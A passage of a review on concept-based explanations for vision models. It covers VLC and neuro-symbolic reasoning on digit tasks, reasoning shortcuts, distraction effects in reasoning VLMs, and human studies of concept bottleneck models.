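| Prism | 50.2 → 46.2 → 30.7 | 51.1 → 50.2 → 50.5 | 58.3 → 55.1 → 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 → 1.9 → 0.0 | 85.7 → 45.4 → 42.7 | 96.6 → 91.2 → 84.7 |
| VLC | 54.6 → 57.8 → 52.1 | 97.4 → 72.8 → 60.3 | 96.0 → 90.0 → 92.2 |

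Fine-tuning worked very well on pictures like those used in training but hardly at all on pictures with more digits. On five-digit XOR, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than guessing. Three binary digits have only eight combinations, so each appears about 1,250 times in the 10,000 training pictures. A model can memorise the eight answers without learning anything that applies to five digits.

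VLC was the most accurate method in five of the six tests with more objects, and ViperGPT was slightly ahead in the other. But VLC's accuracy on XOR still fell by 37 points when the number of digits increased from three to seven.

The comparison with Prism is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. Prism's VLM reads the digits about as well as VLC's, and on three-digit XOR it read 97% of the pictures correctly. Prism's language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the language model struggles with logical rules, but they prompted it to output only "True" or "False" without explaining, so it had to combine the digits without writing out any steps. It would probably have done better if it had worked through them one at a time.

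ViperGPT's failures also come mostly from recognition rather than reasoning. The three programs GPT-4o wrote for it were all correct, so Python applied the rules as exactly as a circuit would. ViperGPT lost accuracy because its detector, Grounding DINO, couldn't pick out the separate digits in the addition pictures. VLC's lead over ViperGPT on these tasks therefore comes from better recognition. Supplying the rule does protect against bad programs, though. When CodeLlama-13B wrote the code instead of GPT-4o, two of the three programs were wrong, and accuracy on addition fell almost to zero.

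VLC is also faster than ViperGPT because it calls the VLM only once per picture. It took 202 seconds to process the 3,000 test pictures for three-digit addition, compared with 2,106 for ViperGPT. The fine-tuned VLM took 40 seconds because it needed no worked examples in its prompt.

### Where VLC's errors come from

Because VLC receives the correct rule, it can give a wrong answer only if the VLM has misread the picture. Chen and colleagues measure concept accuracy as the share of pictures in which the VLM identifies every object correctly, which is stricter than the per-concept measures used for bottleneck models. On XOR, this share fell from 97.1% with three digits to 64.5% with five and 48.8% with seven.

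Accuracy must fall somewhat as rows get longer, because the VLM has more digits to misread. If it misreads each digit with probability q, independently of the others, it reads a whole row of m digits correctly with probability (1 − q)^m. The result for three digits implies a q of about 1%. At that rate, the VLM should read 95% of five-digit rows and 93% of seven-digit rows correctly. The measured accuracy of 48.8% on seven-digit rows implies that it misreads nearly 10% of their digits.

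The answers fit this explanation. The XOR is right whenever the number of misread digits is even, which happens with probability

[1 + (1 − 2q)^m] / 2

With q at 9.75% and seven digits, this gives 61%, close to VLC's 60.3%. The VLM therefore seems to read each digit less accurately when there are more of them, even though the digits come from the same handwriting dataset. Other factors also matter, since accuracy on addition was almost the same with six digits in the picture as with fourteen.

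Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the VLM to name the objects, again using only pictures of three objects. The next table shows the percentage of pictures read entirely correctly and the percentage of correct answers, before and after this training.

| Task | All objects right, before | All objects right, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 54.5 → 57.8 → 52.1 | 86.5 → 68.3 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 57.8 → 52.1 | 86.5 → 68.3 → 53.1 |
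| XOR | 97.1 → 64.5 → 48.8 | 99.8 → 88.4 → 74.9 | 97.4 → 72.8 → 60.3 | 99.8 → 90.5 → 83.8 |
| Shapes and colours | 91.5 → 73.0 → 62.4 | 100.0 → 96.5 → 85.8 | 96.0 → 90.0 → 92.2 | 100.0 → 99.2 → 97.4 |

Learning to name objects carried over to longer pictures much better than learning to give answers, except on seven-digit addition, which improved by only one point. However, the recognition training included the identity of every object, while the end-to-end training included only the answer. A fairer comparison for VLC would be a VLM fine-tuned to write down the objects first and then the answer.

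Larger VLMs were also better at recognition. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL recognised every object correctly in a larger share of five-object pictures than the 3-billion-parameter version, by 13 percentage points on addition, 19 on XOR and 58 on shapes. When the same models had to give the XOR directly, accuracy stayed around 50% at every size. Using a larger language model in Prism raised accuracy on five-digit XOR by only two percentage points, but here too the model was told not to explain its answer.

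Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with InternVL3.5-8B, a newer VLM.

| Method | Addition | XOR | Shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.7 → 37.9 → 13.5 | 99.9 → 47.9 → 53.6 | 100.0 → 95.3 → 97.7 |
| VLC | 85.9 → 82.6 → 78.7 | 95.9 → 95.4 → 87.4 | 99.3 → 97.8 → 98.0 |

VLC's XOR results now imply that the VLM misreads only 1% to 2% of the digits at every length, so the steep decline was mostly due to the older model's weakness. The fine-tuned model did nearly as well as VLC on shapes, although it had trained on only three at a time. Fine-tuning can therefore sometimes teach a model to apply a rule to more objects than it saw in training, though it still failed completely on XOR.

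Changes in appearance gave VLC a smaller advantage. Using Qwen2.5-VL again, Chen and colleagues turned the digits red or rotated them by ten degrees. On three-digit XOR, the fine-tuned model stayed above 99%. On addition with rotated digits, it scored 63.6%, compared with 39.4% for VLC and 72.5% for VLC with recognition training. When the shapes had colours absent from the training pictures, the fine-tuned model fell from almost 100% to 79.8%, while VLC with recognition training scored 98.1%. Both had difficulty with unfamiliar shapes, where the fine-tuned model scored 72.9% and VLC with recognition training scored 80.6%.

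### Right answers with wrong explanations

VLC's explanation is the list of objects plus the rule, and a person can check both against the picture. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct list. With seven shapes and no recognition training, VLC answered 92.2% of the pictures correctly but listed the objects without error in only 62.4%. A correct list always produces a correct answer here, so for 29.8% of the pictures VLC gave a right answer based on a wrong list. These are almost a third of all its right answers.

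Many recognition errors don't change the result of the shape rule, because a single mismatched pair is enough to make the answer "false". If a picture contains a red circle and a blue circle, the VLM can call a square a triangle and the answer is still "false". Part of the difference may also come from the scoring, if it marks a list as wrong for naming the right shapes in a different order.

On XOR, two misread digits cancel out. Of VLC's right answers on seven digits, 19% came from rows with an even number of mistakes. If a person corrects only one of two mistakes, the answer changes from right to wrong. This is a simple case of the harmful partial corrections that Verghese and colleagues studied, and it can happen without leaked information. With addition, a misread digit nearly always changes the sum, so right answers rarely hide mistakes.

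### Reasoning shortcuts

The VLM in VLC never learns its concepts from the answers, so its recognition mistakes are accidental. Many other neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a stated rule, train the network on answers alone. The network can then learn wrong concepts that always lead to right answers, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gave the first in-depth analysis of this problem, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review it in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

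XOR gives a clean example. Suppose a network estimates the probability pᵢ that digit i is a 1. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this type, finds the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the digit combinations that produce it. For two digits, this is

P(XOR = 1) = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

If the network swaps 0 and 1, each p becomes 1 − p. The two terms then trade places, so the sum stays the same. The swapped network therefore has the same training loss as the correct one, however many pictures of two digits are in the training set.

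With three digits, the same network is always wrong. The digits 1, 0, 0 have an XOR of 1, but the network classifies them as 0, 1, 1, which have an XOR of 0. Swapping every digit preserves the answer for rows of even length and reverses it for rows of odd length. A system trained on pairs could therefore score 100% on new pairs and 0% on triples, even though its rule is correct. Before testing it on triples, one could find the problem only by inspecting its concepts.

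In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced rsbench, the source of VLC's test pictures. One of its tools, countrss, counts the ways of assigning concepts that give the right answer for every training example. For three-digit XOR with all eight combinations in the training data, there are 24. The system can order the three positions in 3! = 6 ways, and for each order it can swap 0 and 1 in none of the positions or in any two of them, which gives 6 × 4 = 24. One of these assignments is the intended one, and the other 23 are shortcuts. For three-digit AND, only the six orderings work. If the same detector reads every position, none of the XOR shortcuts remain, so the number of shortcuts depends on the network's design as well as the rule.

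Shortcuts can also be dangerous. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A system that confuses the two always stops when it should, but its explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian may be "red light". If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, it may mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on three of their tasks. In the first, the models add two digits, but the training pairs contain only even or only odd digits. The second is about patterns of shapes and colours. The third uses computer-drawn traffic scenes and has a second test, in which the ambulance rule applies. The table gives F1 scores.

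| Model | Addition, labels and concepts | Shapes, labels and concepts | Traffic, labels and concepts | Traffic labels, ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.87, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66, 0.05 | 0.77, 0.35 | 0.82, 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.59 | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.45 |
| CLIP-based network | 0.62, 0.04 | 0.99, 0.32 | 0.90, 0.43 | 0.81 |

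On addition, DeepProbLog got most of the sums right but identified almost none of the digits correctly. The bottleneck model had the best concepts on every task because it also received a few concept labels, but its linear label predictor was too simple for the rules about shapes and traffic. All four models did worse under the ambulance rule. The model with the best traffic concepts scored lowest under that rule and the model with the worst scored highest, so better concepts alone did not make these models more robust. The concept scores for the CLIP-based network are less certain because Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract its concepts after training.

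Concept labels are the most reliable remedy, and sometimes very few are enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each new input with labelled examples of the concepts. With one labelled example per concept, this raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on the addition task and from 25% to 94% on the shapes.

An ordinary bottleneck trained without concept labels has even more freedom, because it also learns its label predictor. A network that swaps 0 and 1 gives wrong answers on three digits under the true XOR rule, but a flexible label predictor could learn the reversed rule and still output the correct labels. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut and report that such shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Concept labels help less here, because a model with accurate concepts can still learn the wrong rule.

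Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that a pretrained VLM would be less prone to shortcuts, because it has already learned the differences between digits, colours and shapes from an enormous number of captions. But they urge caution, citing Debole and colleagues' audit among other evidence.

Another comparison supports the use of pretrained models. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compared networks trained through a program with the VLM Gemini, which was prompted to supply the same program's inputs. The trained networks sometimes gave more right answers, but in most of those cases their intermediate concepts were wrong and happened to lead to the right result. In one example, a network misjudged an object's size, but the answer was still right because the program ignored that object.

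### Traffic rules and missing rules

Chen and colleagues also tried VLC on the traffic scenes from rsbench. The system must decide which of four actions are safe: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules refer to 21 kinds of object or condition, such as a green light or a stop sign. The shifted test uses combinations of actions that are missing from the training data.

Before recognition training, Qwen2.5-VL did not get all 21 concepts right in any picture. After training, it did so in 37.3% of pictures with familiar combinations and 31.9% of pictures with new ones. With the trained VLM, VLC was the most accurate method on both tests, so the rules still helped. However, the explanations for about two-thirds of the pictures still contained at least one error.

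VLC also needs the rule written as a formula. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to do this from plain descriptions, using five wordings for each task. For three-digit XOR, its formulas agreed with the true rule on 80% of possible inputs. For the shape rule, the formulas that compiled agreed on 45%, and for addition on less than 1%. However, Qwen2.5-7B is a weak language model, and Boolean addition is awkward to write out in full. In the ViperGPT tests, GPT-4o wrote correct Python for all three tasks from similar descriptions. Since Python can replace the circuit, it looks practical to have a stronger model write the rule as a program once and a person check it.

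### Reasoning in words

Reasoning VLMs write out a chain of human-readable steps before answering, and they need no separate rule program. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to these steps when a picture contains a true but irrelevant detail. Their benchmark, Distract-Bench, has 506 pictures based on questions from three existing benchmarks, mostly about mathematics. People designed the first 100 distractions. GPT-5.5 then planned similar edits for other pictures, and an image generator made them. People checked that each added detail left the correct answer unchanged.

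The most useful comparisons are between a base model and versions of it with extra training in reasoning. The last column shows accuracy with distractions as a percentage of accuracy without them.

| Model | Original pictures | With distractions | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| Five reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 84.4–90.3% |
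| Qwen3-VL | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% |

With distractions, all six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than their base models, retaining 5.0 percentage points less on average. Weaker image perception doesn't explain this, because when Sun and colleagues applied noise, blur and other corruptions to the same 506 pictures, the reasoning versions retained slightly more of their accuracy than the base models, by an average of 1.3 points.

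The effect is small in the newer models. With distractions, the two versions of Qwen3-VL differ by 2.6 percentage points, or about 13 pictures. Both versions retained more of their accuracy than any version of Qwen2.5-VL, so the newer generation made a larger difference than reasoning training.

In the written steps, GPT-5 mentioned the irrelevant detail for 9.1% of its right answers and 53.4% of its wrong ones. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the figures were 32.2% and 67.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models often take the detail as evidence and carry it through to a wrong answer. Some of the difference could also arise because a model may mention more details when a question is already hard for it. Even so, such a mention is a useful sign to a reader that the answer may be wrong.

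A circuit uses only its inputs, but irrelevant objects can still cause errors in VLC because the VLM may include them in the list it gives the circuit. If a page number "1" appeared beside a row of binary digits and the VLM included it, the XOR would be wrong. The mistake would at least be easy to find, because the list would have one digit too many.

No study appears to have compared the two approaches directly. Chen and colleagues did not test a reasoning VLM, and the models they used are far weaker than the best models of December 2026. A current model that writes down the digits and combines them one by one might well solve seven-digit XOR without a circuit. Testing it on much longer rows, and scoring both the digits it writes down and its final answer, would show whether it applies the rule as reliably as a program does.

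## Whether concept explanations help people decide

Researchers can test whether people find a concept explanation plausible, can predict the model's answer from it, or make better decisions with it. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, a plausible explanation for a wrong answer may persuade someone to accept that answer.

### Finding an explanation plausible

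Human evaluations of VLM-supervised bottlenecks have mostly measured plausibility. Gong and colleagues tested their model, PCBM-ReD, by showing 39 volunteers an image, the model's prediction, and the concepts that contributed most to it. The volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how visually identifiable the concepts were, how faithfully they described the image, and how clear their causal link to the class was. PCBM-ReD's concepts got better ratings than concepts that a language model had written without seeing any images.

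"Faithfully" here refers to the image, not the model. A volunteer can see whether "yellow beak" fits the picture, but not whether the model's score depended on the beak. A model that recognised the species and then listed its typical attributes could get high ratings on all three questions.

The 477 crowd workers who judged LaBo's phrases for Yang and colleagues also rated concepts without using them to make decisions. In *CFM* (2026), which describes a vision model with named concepts, crowd workers rated the concepts, their names and the links between them. The 1,100 links included 110 random ones, which can help identify raters who approve of everything.

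### Predicting the model's answer

None of the studies in this section tested whether people shown a model's concepts, but not its answer, could predict that answer. Two of the studies disagree about what earlier work found. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, say that concept explanations have helped people predict a model's outputs. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, say that they have underperformed at this and at revealing bias. Both papers cite the same 2022 study by Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan.

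The display can also leave out information that a person needs. In experiments by Bogani and colleagues, participants saw only whether the model detected each concept, but the model also used the strength of each detection. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different answers.

### Deciding about emails and sparrows

The 705 online participants in those experiments made the final decisions themselves. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, and the most accurate participants earned a bonus.

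Bogani and colleagues built a bottleneck with six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. One group of participants had no help, a second saw only the model's label, and a third saw the label and the concepts. A fourth could click on a concept to reverse it and see whether the label changed. They chose the ten items so that the model was right on eight.

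| Help | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the label. They scored just two or three percentage points above the 80% they would have gotten by accepting every label.

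Explanations should help most when the model is wrong. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. But people who could edit the concepts saw the same information and were not significantly more accurate than the label-only group.

The result did not replicate in the sparrow experiment either. The averages imply that when the model was wrong, people were right about 69% of the time without help, 55% with the label, 50% with fixed concepts and 60% with editable ones. None of these differences was significant, and they provide no evidence that fixed concepts protected people from the model's mistakes.

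The best evidence that editing concepts helps comes from the sparrow task. People were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they changed none. About a third of the group never changed a concept. The rest were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than the label-only group at 79% (p = 0.049).

This comparison removes the least active people from one group but not from the other. Bogani and colleagues accept that motivation may explain part of the gain, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it because the same exclusion did not improve results on the email task. Their argument isn't conclusive, since motivation may matter more in an unfamiliar task.

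People also left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. Some email concepts are hard to judge. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

The names of some bird concepts may have added to the confusion. Bogani and colleagues renamed CUB's "brown crown" as "crested head", although the detector had learned from crown-colour labels. A participant who saw no crest and switched the concept off was therefore changing the model's value for crown colour.

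Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a model's correct labels. When the label was correct, each additional wrong concept lowered the estimated odds of a right answer by 28% in the group with fixed concepts. There was no such drop in the group with editable concepts. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), and no picture had more than two wrong concepts.

The comparison with unaided people is less reliable for sparrows because 196 of the 551 people recruited failed an attention check, 130 of them in the unaided group. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make help look less beneficial. The bird model used CLIP's image features but human concept labels, so the experiment did not test a bottleneck supervised by a VLM.

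### Robots with known concepts

*Measuring What Matters* replaces the person with a program, which corrects concepts before the bottleneck gives the final answer. The task is to classify drawings of robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". The researchers wrote the rule themselves, so they know the true value of every concept. Counting each feature as 1 if present and 0 if absent, a robot's score is

6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

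A robot with a positive score is usually a Glorp. For example, a robot with a round head, round body, pointy feet and elbows scores 6 + 6 + 8 − 2 − 16.5 = 1.5. Knees lower the score to −1.5, which makes it a Drent. The bottleneck's input drawings are only 32 pixels wide, and it can't detect knees better than chance.

The program prompts for corrections only when they are fairly likely to change the answer. There are three correctors: a "perfect" one that supplies the true values, a simulated "expert" that is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that receives a larger version of the drawing.

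The researchers also varied the concept list. The "true" list contains the features in the rule except elbows. The "discovered" list is what an annotator might write after seeing the training robots, with six specific foot shapes in place of "pointy feet". The other three lists are automated. In one, CLIP labels the discovered concepts. In another, a language model writes the concepts. The last consists of single words ranked by CLIP. The table gives accuracy for a plain bottleneck on the first two lists and a label-free CBM on the automated ones. Entries with three figures are for the perfect corrector, the expert and the language model, in that order.

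| Concept list | No correction | At most one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% | 91.8%, 88.6%, 83.9% | 92.0%, 86.0%, 83.6% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 83.5%, 81.8%, 80.5% | 85.7%, 80.5%, 80.3% |
| Discovered, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 60.8%, 57.6%, 59.1% | 53.6%, 52.3%, 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6%, 61.9%, 52.8% | 64.1%, 55.4%, 41.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1%, 68.3%, 64.8% | 68.4%, 58.7%, 49.9% |

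An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy. With the true list, the bottleneck was well above that after one perfect correction and about equal to it after one expert correction. The language model, like the expert, was right on about 80% of concepts overall, but its corrections slightly lowered accuracy. Its answers about knees, the concept that most often needs correcting, were no better than guesses. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, accuracy rose to 88.5% with the language model's corrections and fell to 84.0% with the expert's.

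More corrections were not always better. The expert's result fell from 88.6% to 86.0% when it corrected every concept, probably because it overwrote some that the bottleneck had predicted correctly.

With the discovered list of concepts, the bottleneck remained less accurate than the ordinary network even after every concept had been corrected. In the test set, 40% of the robots had a foot shape that was missing from the training set, so no concept on the list could describe their feet. After the corrections, the bottleneck was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

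With automatically generated concept lists, even replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the answers worse, because the label predictor relied on leaked information that the correction removed. The same happened on real images. When a program corrected every concept on the Derm7pt skin images, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 83.8% for a bottleneck trained on human labels but went from 69.7% to 68.8% for a label-free CBM. On 25 CUB species, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% for the bottleneck trained on human labels and fell from 84.8% to 44.5% for the label-free CBM, though the CUB figures come from a single training run.

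A plausible rule about the concepts can also make corrections less useful. The researchers prevented the label predictor from treating knees as evidence against "Glorp", a restriction someone might impose after seeing knees on both kinds of robot. Accuracy before correction rose because the model no longer used a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the restriction.

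A second task measures how much checking a person could avoid. The model decides whether a completed Sudoku is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It passes uncertain boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. When the digits were legible, a plain concept bottleneck could decide 79.8% of boards without a person, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network.

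If a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board, the share of boards rose to 84.0%. After subtracting the share of concepts checked, the work saved was 81.9%. Checking every concept raised the share of boards to 88.5% but lowered the work saved to 74.5%. These figures assume the person never makes a mistake.

### People and shifted images

None of these studies was designed to test people under distribution shift. Bogani and colleagues used ordinary test items. The experiment with unfamiliar robot feet did involve a shift, but its correctors were simulated. Furby and colleagues' experiment with 104 Blackjack players came closest, though they did not describe it as a test of shift.

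A concept bottleneck model predicted concepts from the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand, and used them to suggest a move. One version was trained on standard cards and was 98.9% accurate. The other was trained on a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens, which lowered its accuracy to 81.3%. Some players could correct the concepts with sliders. The table shows how often the players' own moves were right.

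| What players had | Model trained on standard cards | Model trained on altered cards |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, which they used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders, which they did not use | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy across the two models (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Corrections made with the sliders appeared to help with the model trained on altered cards, but with the other model, players who used the sliders did slightly worse than those who did not. The overall effect of corrections was not significant. Each group had about 13 players, and players chose whether to use the sliders.

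Furby and colleagues also asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin lesions. The model was right on 70% of the pictures and the experts on 78.3%, but the study had no unaided group for comparison. Experts agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time when they edited concepts and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helps people trust the model to the right degree. But experts may have edited more often when they already disagreed with the model.

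People have had more success editing a model for shifted data. Furby and colleagues describe a study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in which people chose which concepts to delete after a distribution shift. Their choices worked better than random deletion and almost as well as fine-tuning. Like the students who tested CBDebug, these people were improving a model for later use, not using it to decide individual cases.
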